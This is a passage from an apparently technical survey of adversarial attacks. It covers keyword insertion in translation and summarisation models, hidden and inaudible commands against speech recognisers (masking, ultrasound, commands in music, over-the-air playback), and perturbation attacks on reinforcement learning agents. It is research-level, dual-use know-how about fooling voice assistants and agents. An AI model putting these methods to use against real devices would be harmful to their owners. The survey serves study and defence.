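Attacks on translation and summarisation systems, which also output whole sentences, often had a goal stricter than causing any error but looser than producing one exact sentence. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. In summaries of news sentences from the Gigaword collection, they could insert one keyword 99.8% of the time by changing about two words of the input, but three keywords only 43.0% of the time, by changing about nine. Some of these successes are doubtful, because the attack added words related to the keywords to the input. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, it changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended", so a summary that mentions police and arrests is arguably correct. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level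 Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) extended HotFlip to remove or replace one word in a translation. In one case, a misspelling of the German "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath". They argued that such goals test an attack better than general damage does, because translation systems were so fragile that random edits did almost as much harm as chosen ones. Inserting a letter into every German word lowered the BLEU score to 4.31 with random letters and 3.91 with chosen ones. Removing a particular word, by contrast, took an average of 6.5 character changes with random edits and 1.9 with chosen ones. Replacing a word was much harder, and the success rate was less than a tenth as high when the new word was the system's hundredth choice as when it was the second.

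### Transfer between recognisers

Carlini and Wagner left open whether their examples would transfer to other recognisers. This matters in practice because companies rarely publish the parameters of their voice assistants.

Untargeted attacks had already transferred between systems to some extent. Cisse and colleagues played a few of their altered clips to the Google Voice application on a phone. It transcribed the original recordings almost perfectly, but it transcribed the altered version of "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) measured transfer more systematically, using an attack based on signal processing. Clips made against the model that was hardest to fool also worked on each of the other models at least 42% of the time.

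In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether audio that makes one speech recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase also works on another. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 adversarial examples for eleven phrases, such as "open the door", and played each to the other copies. None transferred, and the chosen phrase never appeared among another copy's ten most probable transcriptions. The result was the same when the copies also shared the random seed that sets their starting parameters, because graphics cards introduce small random differences during training. About 240,000 more examples, made with a second attack called projected gradient descent, also failed to transfer.

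Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by targeting the transcription that the recogniser already ranked second most likely. Of these examples, 6.5% transferred with small perturbations and 40% with large ones. When the target was the third most likely transcription, 3.0% and 31% transferred.

One apparent exception was CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. Its examples were made for the open-source recogniser Kaldi but also worked on the commercial iFlytek, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the same Kaldi model. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argued instead that the attack may have transferred because its designers had made the perturbations withstand random noise, which may matter more than how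 similar the two models are. On this view, the thousands of failed examples were fitted too closely to one copy of DeepSpeech.

Later results support parts of both explanations. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied newer recognisers that use self-supervised learning, in which a model first learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of the sound. They built 85 adversarial examples against two such models at once and used a third to decide when each example was good enough. They also switched off random parts of the models during the attack so that the perturbation could not depend on small details of any one model. The score below is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's phrase, so 50% roughly means that half the words came out as planned.

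| Recognisers attacked by transfer | Score for the chosen phrase |
|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised training on similar recordings | 50% to 81% |
| Two with self-supervised training on other recordings | 20% and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised training | 6% to 8% |

When Olivier and colleagues trained one of these designs without the self-supervised stage, attacks almost stopped transferring to or from it. More general perturbations therefore helped only between models that had learned in a similar way. Even the best score falls short of the standard set by Carlini and Wagner, who counted only exact matches.

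They explain the difficulty by arguing that a chosen phrase is an extremely specific target. There are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words, compared with ten labels in CIFAR-10. To test this on CIFAR-10, they required an attack to fix the classifier's first several choices in order, rather than only the first. Transfer fell from above 30% to about 10% as the list grew, while success on the original model stayed above 95%. On speech, they asked only for the word "But" at the start of an otherwise unchanged transcription, and 18% of the examples transferred. These experiments are strong evidence that specific targets transfer badly. The other part of their explanation, that self-supervised models share more of the features an attacker exploits, is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

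Recent recognisers are still easy to disrupt in this way. Many organisations take a public model, fine-tune it on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues built untargeted perturbations using only four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and tested them on copies fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. This fits the suspicion about iFlytek, at least for untargeted errors. Whisper's mistakes could be hard to spot, because it sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and thanks for watching.

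Ordinary adversarial training lowered the error rate under attack to 42.8%. Training on perturbations built partly from the public model, as an attacker would build them, lowered it to 27.8% but raised the error rate on clean recordings from 16.4% to 18.9%. An attacker with full access to the defended model could still push the error rate above 50%. Nafez and colleagues did not test chosen phrases, so their results do not show whether an attacker could use a public model to make a private copy transcribe a particular command.

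## Whether people can hear an audio attack, and whether it survives playback

Carlini and Wagner called the perturbations that made DeepSpeech transcribe a chosen phrase "nearly inaudible". They inferred this from the size of the perturbations and invited readers to listen for themselves. The average level was −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was 2.8% as high as the recording's. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, that corresponds to about 0.08% of the power. Carlini and Wagner compared it to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, though people can often hear that noise once the talking stops.

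Suppose the largest reading in a recording is 10,000 and the perturbation reaches 282 throughout. During a vowel loud enough to reach 10,000, the perturbation is 2.8% as large as the speech. In a pause containing only a faint hiss with readings of up to 100, it is nearly three times as large as the hiss. The relative level is −31 dB in both places, because it compares the perturbation's highest peak with the highest peak in the whole recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, say that limiting the perturbation's largest reading tends to spread it evenly over a recording, pauses included.

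### Hearing thresholds in place of the norm

Whether people hear a faint sound also depends on its pitch, because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. This effect is called auditory masking. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz can make a faint tone at 1,050 hertz inaudible while leaving one at 5,000 hertz easy to hear. Lea Schönherr, a speech researcher, explains in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019) that when the ear is processing one frequency, people can't hear other quiet sounds for a few milliseconds. MP3 compression discards parts of a recording that masking makes inaudible.

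The masking threshold is the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound. To calculate it, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency. It then calculates how much each loud peak raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, and combines this with the faintest level people can hear in silence. This gives a separate limit for every frequency in every window, whereas the norm sets one limit for the whole recording.

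Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used such thresholds to restrict changes to recordings that they fed into Kaldi, the open-source recogniser. Qin and colleagues turned the threshold into a penalty. With p(k) for the perturbation's level at frequency k and θ(k) for the threshold there, both in decibels, the penalty for one window is

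average over all k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the masking threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation at 46 dB adds 6 to the penalty and one at 38 dB adds nothing. The attack minimises this penalty together with the recogniser's loss for the chosen phrase. Its final stage does not limit the perturbation's norm, so the perturbation can be fairly loud wherever the recording masks it.

Measures of overall noise can rank perturbations differently from measures based on hearing thresholds. Schönherr and colleagues let some perturbations exceed the thresholds by up to 20 dB and others not at all. The looser rule gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio (21.8 dB against 19.4), meaning less noise, but also a larger average excess over the thresholds (5.5 dB against 3.1). Listeners favoured the stricter rule by a small margin.

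Strict thresholds made the search harder but rarely made it fail. With up to 5,000 steps, Kaldi output exactly the chosen text in 91 to 98 of 100 attempts, depending on the kind of recording and how far the attack was allowed to exceed the thresholds. Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser, and succeeded with all 1,000 of their chosen sentences, whereas Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

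### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings over headphones in a soundproof room. The word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody picked up the hidden text. This is good evidence that the altered recordings were valid, since people still heard the original words, but the test gives little evidence about whether they heard added noise. In a second test, listeners rated sound quality with the original available for comparison. They rated the versions made with hearing thresholds higher than those made without them, but usually lower than the original.

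Qin and colleagues tested audibility more directly. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person did 20 tasks of the same kind, wore headphones and could replay the clips. The table compares the new perturbations with those that Carlini and Wagner's method produced for the same phrases.

| Question | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
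|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When people heard a single clip, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. When they could compare it with the original, they still told the masked version apart more often than chance. The single-clip test is closer to a real attack, because the victim doesn't normally have the original. By that standard, masking made the changes imperceptible, which a small norm was supposed to do but had not, at least for files fed directly into the recogniser.

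### Commands disguised as noise, ultrasound and music

Other attackers hid commands without trying to make a small change to an ordinary recording. Their methods depend on different assumptions about what a listener will notice.

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made sounds that an older recogniser, CMU Sphinx, recognised as commands but that people heard as noise. The attack does not start from an original recording, so a norm cannot be used to measure how much the audio has changed. Listeners notice the sound, but the attacker hopes they will not take it for speech. Only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners matched the meaning of the command, while Sphinx recognised a command in 82 of 100 playbacks from a loudspeaker half a metre away. When the researchers placed the sound between two normally spoken phrases, 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

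Transcription is a demanding test, though. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) gave 500 people easier tasks using sounds generated by the same method. Participants could tell the sounds from the same clips played backwards, complete familiar phrases that began in the disguised speech, and solve simple sums posed in it. Listeners' expectations also matter. Carlini and colleagues had also made disguised commands for Google's recogniser without access to its parameters, and they believed their version of "call 911" was unintelligible. Listeners understood it 94% of the time, more often than the normal recording (87%), perhaps because the phrase is so familiar. The project page for Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues' *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) omits the text of its sample commands, because they become understandable as soon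 as the listener knows the words. A victim who suspects an attack may therefore understand much more than a participant who doesn't know what to expect.

With ultrasound, the owner should hear nothing at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, shifted spoken commands to frequencies above 20,000 hertz, beyond human hearing. A microphone's output is not exactly proportional to its input, and can be approximated as

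output = A · input + B · input²

The squared term creates new frequencies equal to the differences between the input frequencies. If the sound contains tones at 25,000 and 27,000 hertz, the output also contains one at 2,000 hertz, in the range of speech. The microphone in effect recreates the command, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. The fault is in the hardware, so this is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, though it is the best concealed of these attacks.

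In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device, including phones, an Amazon Echo and a car's navigation system, and each type of attack they tried worked on at least one recognition system. The owner could still notice the screen or a spoken reply, but the attacker can also send commands to dim the screen or lower the volume. The attacker needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker nearby. *DolphinAttack* had a maximum range of about 175 cm, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reached an Android phone from more than three metres away and an Echo from more than two. A microphone that suppresses ultrasound can stop the attack.

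People who hear a command hidden in a song can take the sound for ordinary music. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) altered a few seconds of a song until Kaldi recognised a command in it. The researchers played 26 altered clips to 204 people, and nobody identified any word of a command. For files meant to go directly into Kaldi, between 15% and 28% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the type of music.

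For versions that also worked through a loudspeaker, the figure was about 65%. Their signal-to-noise ratio was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 70% as much power as the song, compared with 0.08% at −31 dB. Yet 40% of listeners thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or radio, and only 2.2% thought it was part of the song. The attack can therefore work even when people hear the noise, as long as they misjudge its source.

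### Why playback removes the chosen phrase

A microphone in a room records the sound that reaches it directly, together with weaker, delayed copies reflected from walls and furniture. If x(n) is the nth reading of the original file, the recorded reading is approximately

x(n)·h(0) + x(n − 1)·h(1) + x(n − 2)·h(2) + …

The numbers h(0), h(1) and so on form the room impulse response, which depends on the room's size and surfaces and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The loudspeaker and microphone distort the sound further. Carlini and colleagues noted, for example, that a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce the sharp spikes in some computed waveforms.

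Minimal perturbations do not survive playback, even though ordinary speech survives it fairly well. In simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered recordings rose from 4.47% to 15.42%, while the success rate of Qin and colleagues' masked perturbations fell from 100% to 0%. The search had made the perturbation as small as it could while still producing the chosen phrase, which left little margin for further change. Carlini and Wagner likewise found that random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal recordings removed the phrase.

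MP3 compression is a particular problem for attacks based on masking, because it discards sounds that people can't hear. When Schönherr and colleagues compressed their altered files, Kaldi no longer output the chosen text correctly, but it did not recover the original text either. They doubted that training a recogniser on MP3 files would stop these attacks, and expected it only to force attackers to use audible perturbations. Audible perturbations would still help a defender who wants people to notice attacks.

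An attacker can prepare for such changes by searching for one perturbation that works under many simulated conditions. For rooms, this means minimising the average loss

E[L(t(x + δ), y)]

where y is the chosen phrase, t adds the echo of a randomly chosen room, and E is the average over rooms. The perturbation then can't rely on details that one particular echo would destroy. But it needs a larger margin, which makes it louder. Carlini and Wagner needed about 10 dB more to withstand random noise and about 15 dB more to withstand MP3 compression. Starting from −31 dB, this would raise the perturbation's peak from 2.8% of the recording's to about 9% and 16%.

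Qin and colleagues also used listeners' judgments to measure how audible the perturbations were. They made the perturbations using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others.

| Perturbation | Exact chosen sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Pairs judged different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6% | |
| Made for many rooms | 63% | 100% | 95% |
| Made for many rooms, with masking | 50% | 83% | 71% |

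Masking still helped, but most people could now hear that something was wrong with the altered clips. They reported noise in only 6% of unaltered clips, compared with 19% in the earlier test, probably because the altered clips were now so much noisier. Qin and colleagues cite a similar result for images, where attacks on printed copies needed more than 16 times as much distortion as attacks on digital files.

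### Attacks played in real rooms

An attack can survive simulated echo more easily than real playback, and Qin and colleagues acknowledged that their examples did not fully work through a loudspeaker. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, combined masking with simulated rooms and made an attack that survived physical playback. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) reports that they tested it only in an anechoic chamber. Such a room is built to absorb echoes, which removes most of the difficulty.

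*Imperio* tested perturbations made for a wide range of simulated rooms by playing them in real ones. The attack again targeted Kaldi, with full access to its parameters. The researchers made 20 examples for each condition, played each one five times, and counted the examples that produced exactly the chosen text. In a laboratory with adjustable echo, at most five of the 20 worked, and at most two did when the attack used hearing thresholds. Longer echoes reduced success unless the simulation also modelled more of the echo, which required more noise. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of the 20 worked with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone. One example worked in the office even when the loudspeaker stood outside the open door.

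Schönherr and colleagues concluded that an attacker does better without adapting the perturbation to the room. Their word error rates support this, since the unadapted version had fewer wrong words for speech, music and birdsong. But they count only an exact transcription as a success, and both versions succeeded with six of 60 examples. The safer conclusion is that an attacker doesn't need to know the room.

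The university's article from the same year says the attacks now work "perfectly well over the air", which is hard to reconcile with five successes in 20. But a low average success rate protects a device less than it might seem to, because an attacker can make many examples in advance and use only the most reliable one.

Attacks on commercial devices had to be less well hidden. *Imperio* cites Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack that worked on several devices without access to their parameters, but people could hear the command once they knew what to listen for. *CommanderSong* delivered the short command "open the door" to the commercial recogniser iFlytek through a radio broadcast and through a YouTube video played half a metre from a phone. The command "airplane mode on" never worked when the researchers played it to iFlytek's phone app. All these tests used recognisers from 2020 or earlier,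 so their success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work on current ones.

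## Perturbing every frame a reinforcement learning agent sees

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through rewards. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the agent receives a reward of −1 for every time step in a maze, so it collects the most reward by finding the shortest path. The agent's policy turns each observation into an action, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, such as one game.

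Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games from the screen alone. Each agent's neural network receives the last four frames together, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. For each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows, the network outputs a Q-value. This estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Researchers call this design a deep Q-network, or DQN.

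Huang and colleagues attacked reinforcement learning agents in 2017 by applying the fast gradient sign method to the network's input at every decision. They did not change the game, so the attack could lower the return only by changing the agent's actions.

### The agent's own choice as the label

The fast gradient sign method needs a loss, and the loss needs a correct label, which a game frame doesn't have. Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy already played well and used its preferred action as the label. If π(a | x) is the weight that the policy gives to action a for input x, and a* is the action with the highest weight, the loss is

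J(x) = −log π(a* | x)

Raising J makes the agent less likely to take the action it would otherwise have taken. Attackers had used the same substitute on image classifiers when they did not know the true label.

This loss has no usable gradient for a DQN. If a DQN gives three actions Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, it always takes the first action, so that action has a weight of exactly 1 and the loss is 0. If a tiny change to a pixel moves the first two Q-values to 1.99 and 1.01, the agent still takes the first action and the loss is still 0. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input, so the attacker can't use its sign to choose how to change each pixel.

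Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities:

π(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / (sum of exp(Q(x, b)) over all actions b)

The three actions now have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41, and it changes with any pixel that affects the differences between the Q-values. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

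### One ε, three norms

Let g be the gradient of J and d the number of entries in the input, which is 28,224 for four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Huang and colleagues used three limits on the perturbation, all set by the same ε. If the loss were linear, these would be the best perturbations:

| Limit | Perturbation | Effect at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity at most ε | ε · sign(g) | Every entry moves by 0.001 |
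| L2 at most ε√d | ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂ | The changes have a Euclidean length of 0.168 |
| L1 at most εd | Move the entries with the largest gradients as far as they can go, until the budget runs out | The changes add up to 28.2 |

Changing one entry from black to white, or back, adds 1 to the L1 norm of the perturbation, so an L1 budget of 28.2 allows about 28 such changes, or 0.1% of the input. Turning a grey entry fully black or white adds less than 1, so the same budget allows more of those changes.

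At the same ε, the three attacks allow different amounts of perturbation. Any perturbation that satisfies the L-infinity limit also satisfies the other two, and any that satisfies the L2 limit also satisfies the L1 limit, so the L1 attacker has the most freedom. For an input with four entries, a gradient of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and an ε of 0.1, the linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.12 under the L-infinity limit, 0.18 under L2 and 0.36 under L1. The rise is largest under L1 because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on the first entry.

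### How far the return fell

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used DQN and two algorithms whose policies assign a probability to each action. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how much each update can change the policy, and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learns from many copies of the agent playing in parallel. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points and kept up to three of the best. Sometimes only one performed well enough to keep, as with A3C on Seaquest. Each result is the average return over ten runs of the policy.

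Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. In many cases, an L-infinity perturbation of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were often the most fragile, especially under L-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Huang and colleagues did not report the effect of random noise of the same size. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) made that comparison soon afterwards.

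L1 attacks did the most damage for a given ε. This is partly because of the nested limits, since an L1 perturbation that switches 28 entries has a Euclidean length of about 5.3, more than 30 times that of the L2 perturbation. Still, the attacker has to change surprisingly few entries. In one Pong example, the L1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) fooled an agent playing Breakout by changing a single pixel.

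Training can make agents much harder to attack in this way. Returns in Pong range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reports that an ordinary DQN fell from 21 to −21 under a multi-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 1/255. SA-DQN, whose training discourages it from changing its output within the norm ball, scored 21 at that budget but fell to −19.4 at 3/255.

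In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness to the usual training objective, which reduces the average error of the Q-values. They argue that training should reduce the largest error instead, because an attacker looks for the inputs where the error is largest.

Newer defences withstand larger budgets. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one that removes noise from frames before the agent acts. On Freeway, an undefended DQN scored 34.1 without an attack. The defended agent scored 30.0 under a budget of 1/255 and 29.0 under 15/255, but only 10.6 against an attack with no norm limit that generated realistic frames showing a different situation. Sun and colleagues conclude that the defences had looked strong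 because norm-limited noise barely changes what a frame shows.

### Transfer between policies

There was some reason to expect that attacks would not transfer from one agent to another. Two image classifiers can learn from the same fixed set of pictures, but an agent learns from the frames its own play produces, so two agents trained on the same game may have seen quite different situations.

Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of black-box attacker, both with access to the game. The first knew the training algorithm and the network's design but not the random initialization, and computed its perturbations using another policy trained with the same algorithm. The second didn't know the algorithm either, and used a policy trained with a different one. Both attacks transferred, but they did less damage than white-box attacks, and the least when the algorithms differed. Even then, they cut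 the return significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε. L1 attacks across algorithms were nearly as effective as white-box ones for most combinations of game and algorithm, perhaps because, in Pong for example, any competent policy responds to something that looks like a ball.

These attacks transferred much better than chosen-phrase attacks on speech recognisers, which failed to transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech. But the goals are very different, because an attack on an agent succeeds if it causes any wrong action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

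An earlier paper, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), found that more than 70% of the perturbations built on one DQN also affected a second. The main reason to doubt that attacks would transfer is that agents learn from different experience. These two networks had learned from the same stored experience, so the result is weaker evidence for transfer than it looks.

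Later studies found that transfer can work well in one direction and badly in the other. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It found that 98% of the adversarial states for a PPO policy and 97% of those for a TRPO policy also worked on a policy trained with A2C, a relative of A3C. Only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked on the PPO policy.

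*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. It tested a simple imitation policy and a more recent design, a diffusion policy, on a task called Square. A perturbation built on the diffusion policy cut the simple policy's success rate to 4%, compared with 64% under random noise. A perturbation built on the simple policy left the diffusion policy's success rate at 93%, compared with 96% under random noise.

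The assumption that an attacker has access to the environment is more plausible for an Atari game than for a robot in a factory. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) trains a substitute policy using only recordings of the task, without querying the victim. During the attack, however, the attacker must still read and alter each observation before it reaches the victim's policy.

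### Where the attacker has to stand

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Huang and colleagues point out that their altered inputs become identical to the originals when converted to 8 bits. They present this as a sign of how subtle the attack is, but it also limits where an attacker can make the change. An attacker who controls only the screen cannot display it, since the Atari console has 128 colours. Rounding would erase the change if the attacker made it in a stored 8-bit frame. The attacker therefore has to alter the decimal numbers that the software passes to the network.

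The attack also changes frames the agent has already received. Each frame stays in the network's input for four decisions, and Huang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for all four frames at each decision. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, object that this requires write access to the agent's memory, which they consider too strong an assumption for a realistic attack. When they let the attacker alter only the newest frame, a quarter of the input, a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method could still make an agent playing Space Invaders take the attacker's chosen action up to about 75% of the time. An attack therefore doesn't need access to the older frames, and the results for a budget of 1/255 show that it doesn't need changes too small to store in an image file either.

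But an attacker who can write to the network's input could probably do something simpler, such as replacing the whole frame. Keeping the change small was meant to stop people from noticing it, but usually nobody is watching the grey 84-by-84 frames that an Atari agent receives, so imperceptibility would not help the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about face recognition at an entrance. If guards are present, an intruder's disguise has to look like a real face, but if there is only a camera, the intruder can show it anything.

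*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) gives another reason for a small norm, to evade anomaly detection software. This is more plausible, but the right budget then depends on the detector, which can also compare frames over time.

The 0.001 budget is more useful as a test of the policy than as a model of an attacker. A frame altered that little shows the same game situation, so if the agent starts losing, the policy is at fault. The fake ball in Pong is a less clear case, because a person might also go for the wrong ball. The return doesn't show whether the altered frame would have misled a person too, because it depends on where the real ball is and falls either way.

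Some attackers need no access to the input. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents for simulated robot games. These opponents beat their victims by moving in ways that produced harmful observations, not by playing well.

### Two untested assumptions

Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent's preferred action is the best one. This is reasonable on average because they kept only high-scoring policies, but even a high-scoring policy sometimes prefers a bad action, and an attack that changes that action may help the agent.

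The attack also doesn't account for how bad the new action is. Suppose the Q-values are 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0. Switching from the first action to the second lowers the Q-value by 0.1, while switching to the third lowers it by 5. With the softmax loss, the gradient weights each alternative in proportion to its probability, which is 0.47 for the second action and 0.004 for the third, so it favours the less harmful mistake. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, criticise the attacks of this period for relying on heuristics from image classification instead of being optimised for the attacker's objective.

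The other assumption is that every frame matters equally. The attack uses the same ε at every decision, although a wrong move in Pong matters little while the ball is at the far end of the court and can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. The average return under constant attack does not show which perturbations lowered it, or whether a few well-timed ones would have been enough.

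## Choosing when to attack an agent and what to make it do

An attacker who perturbs every frame wastes many perturbations on moments when the agent's choice hardly matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore kept the limit on the size of each perturbation and also limited the number of time steps at which the attacker could use one.

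### A cap on the number of attacked steps

In an episode of L steps, let bₜ be 1 if the attacker alters the observation sₜ at step t and 0 if not, and let δₜ be the perturbation for that step. With R for the expected return, the attacker's problem is

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where the cap Γ is much smaller than L. The sum counts attacked steps in the same way as the L0 norm counts changed pixels.

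This problem is hard to solve. Each b is a yes-or-no choice, so the attacker can't improve it by following a gradient, and there are more than 10²⁴² ways to pick 250 steps out of 1,000. Nor can the attacker judge each step separately, because one altered frame changes the agent's action and with it the frames that follow. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb. For an agent whose policy gives each action a probability, they calculated the preference gap

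c(s) = highest π(a | s) − lowest π(a | s)

and attacked whenever it reached a threshold β. For a DQN, they used softmax probabilities, as Huang and colleagues had. The idea is that an agent with no clear preference loses little by taking another action, while a strong preference suggests that the choice matters.

For example, take two frames from Pong, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5:

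| Frame | Up | Stay | Down | Gap | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to reach the paddle | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Ball far away | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 | No |

In the first frame, the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the agent choose "down", its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's image attack for this and stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007. In a Pong game they published, attacking such a frame changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent missed the ball. An attack on an earlier frame, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the score.

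"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested A3C and DQN agents on five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game except Pong.

Lin and colleagues arrived at 25% by trying different thresholds and taking the lowest attack rate that did the full damage. The threshold controls the number of attacks only indirectly, so an attacker limited to a fixed number could run out before the most important moment. Lin and colleagues wanted fewer attacks because an attack on every frame is easier to detect, but they did not test a detector. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to predict their surroundings, gives the more practical reason that an attacker may lack the computing power, bandwidth or sensor access to alter every frame.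 The benchmark includes attacks on every nth frame, partly because such an agent's memory can carry the damage from one altered frame into later decisions.

An agent's strong preference for one action doesn't always mean that a wrong move would do great harm. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the preference gap to time attacks on a simulated racing car and found that it favoured straight stretches of road. The agent had strong preferences there because the car earns more reward on straights, but wrong moves did the most harm elsewhere. Attacks timed by the preference gap needed about 80 steps of a 400-step episode to do as much damage as their own attack did in one step.

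Their attack uses a learned model to predict where the car will be three steps later for each of 200 steering angles the attacker could induce. The attacker acts only if one of these angles would change the car's distance from the centre of the road by enough, which tends to happen in corners, where the car is unstable. In Pong, this method made the paddle miss the ball with two attacked steps, while timing the attack by the preference gap took six. The drawback is that someone has to define danger separately for each task.

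More recent attackers learn when to attack. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) kept the yes-or-no variables and the cap, and attacked a simulated self-driving car in episodes of at most 30 steps. One of their attackers, trained by imitating successful earlier attacks, decided at each step whether to attack and what acceleration to make the car choose.

| Largest change to each input | Attacked steps allowed | Collisions when turning left | Collisions when merging |
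|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 83% | 46% |

Attacking three more steps raised the collision rate in every case, by 14 to 38 percentage points. Doubling the permitted change raised the rate in the left turn but not in merging. An attacker allowed larger changes can still make the smaller ones, so the lower collision rates for merging under the larger limit reflect a weakness in this attacker, not a safer car.

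### Noise, old perturbations and the value function

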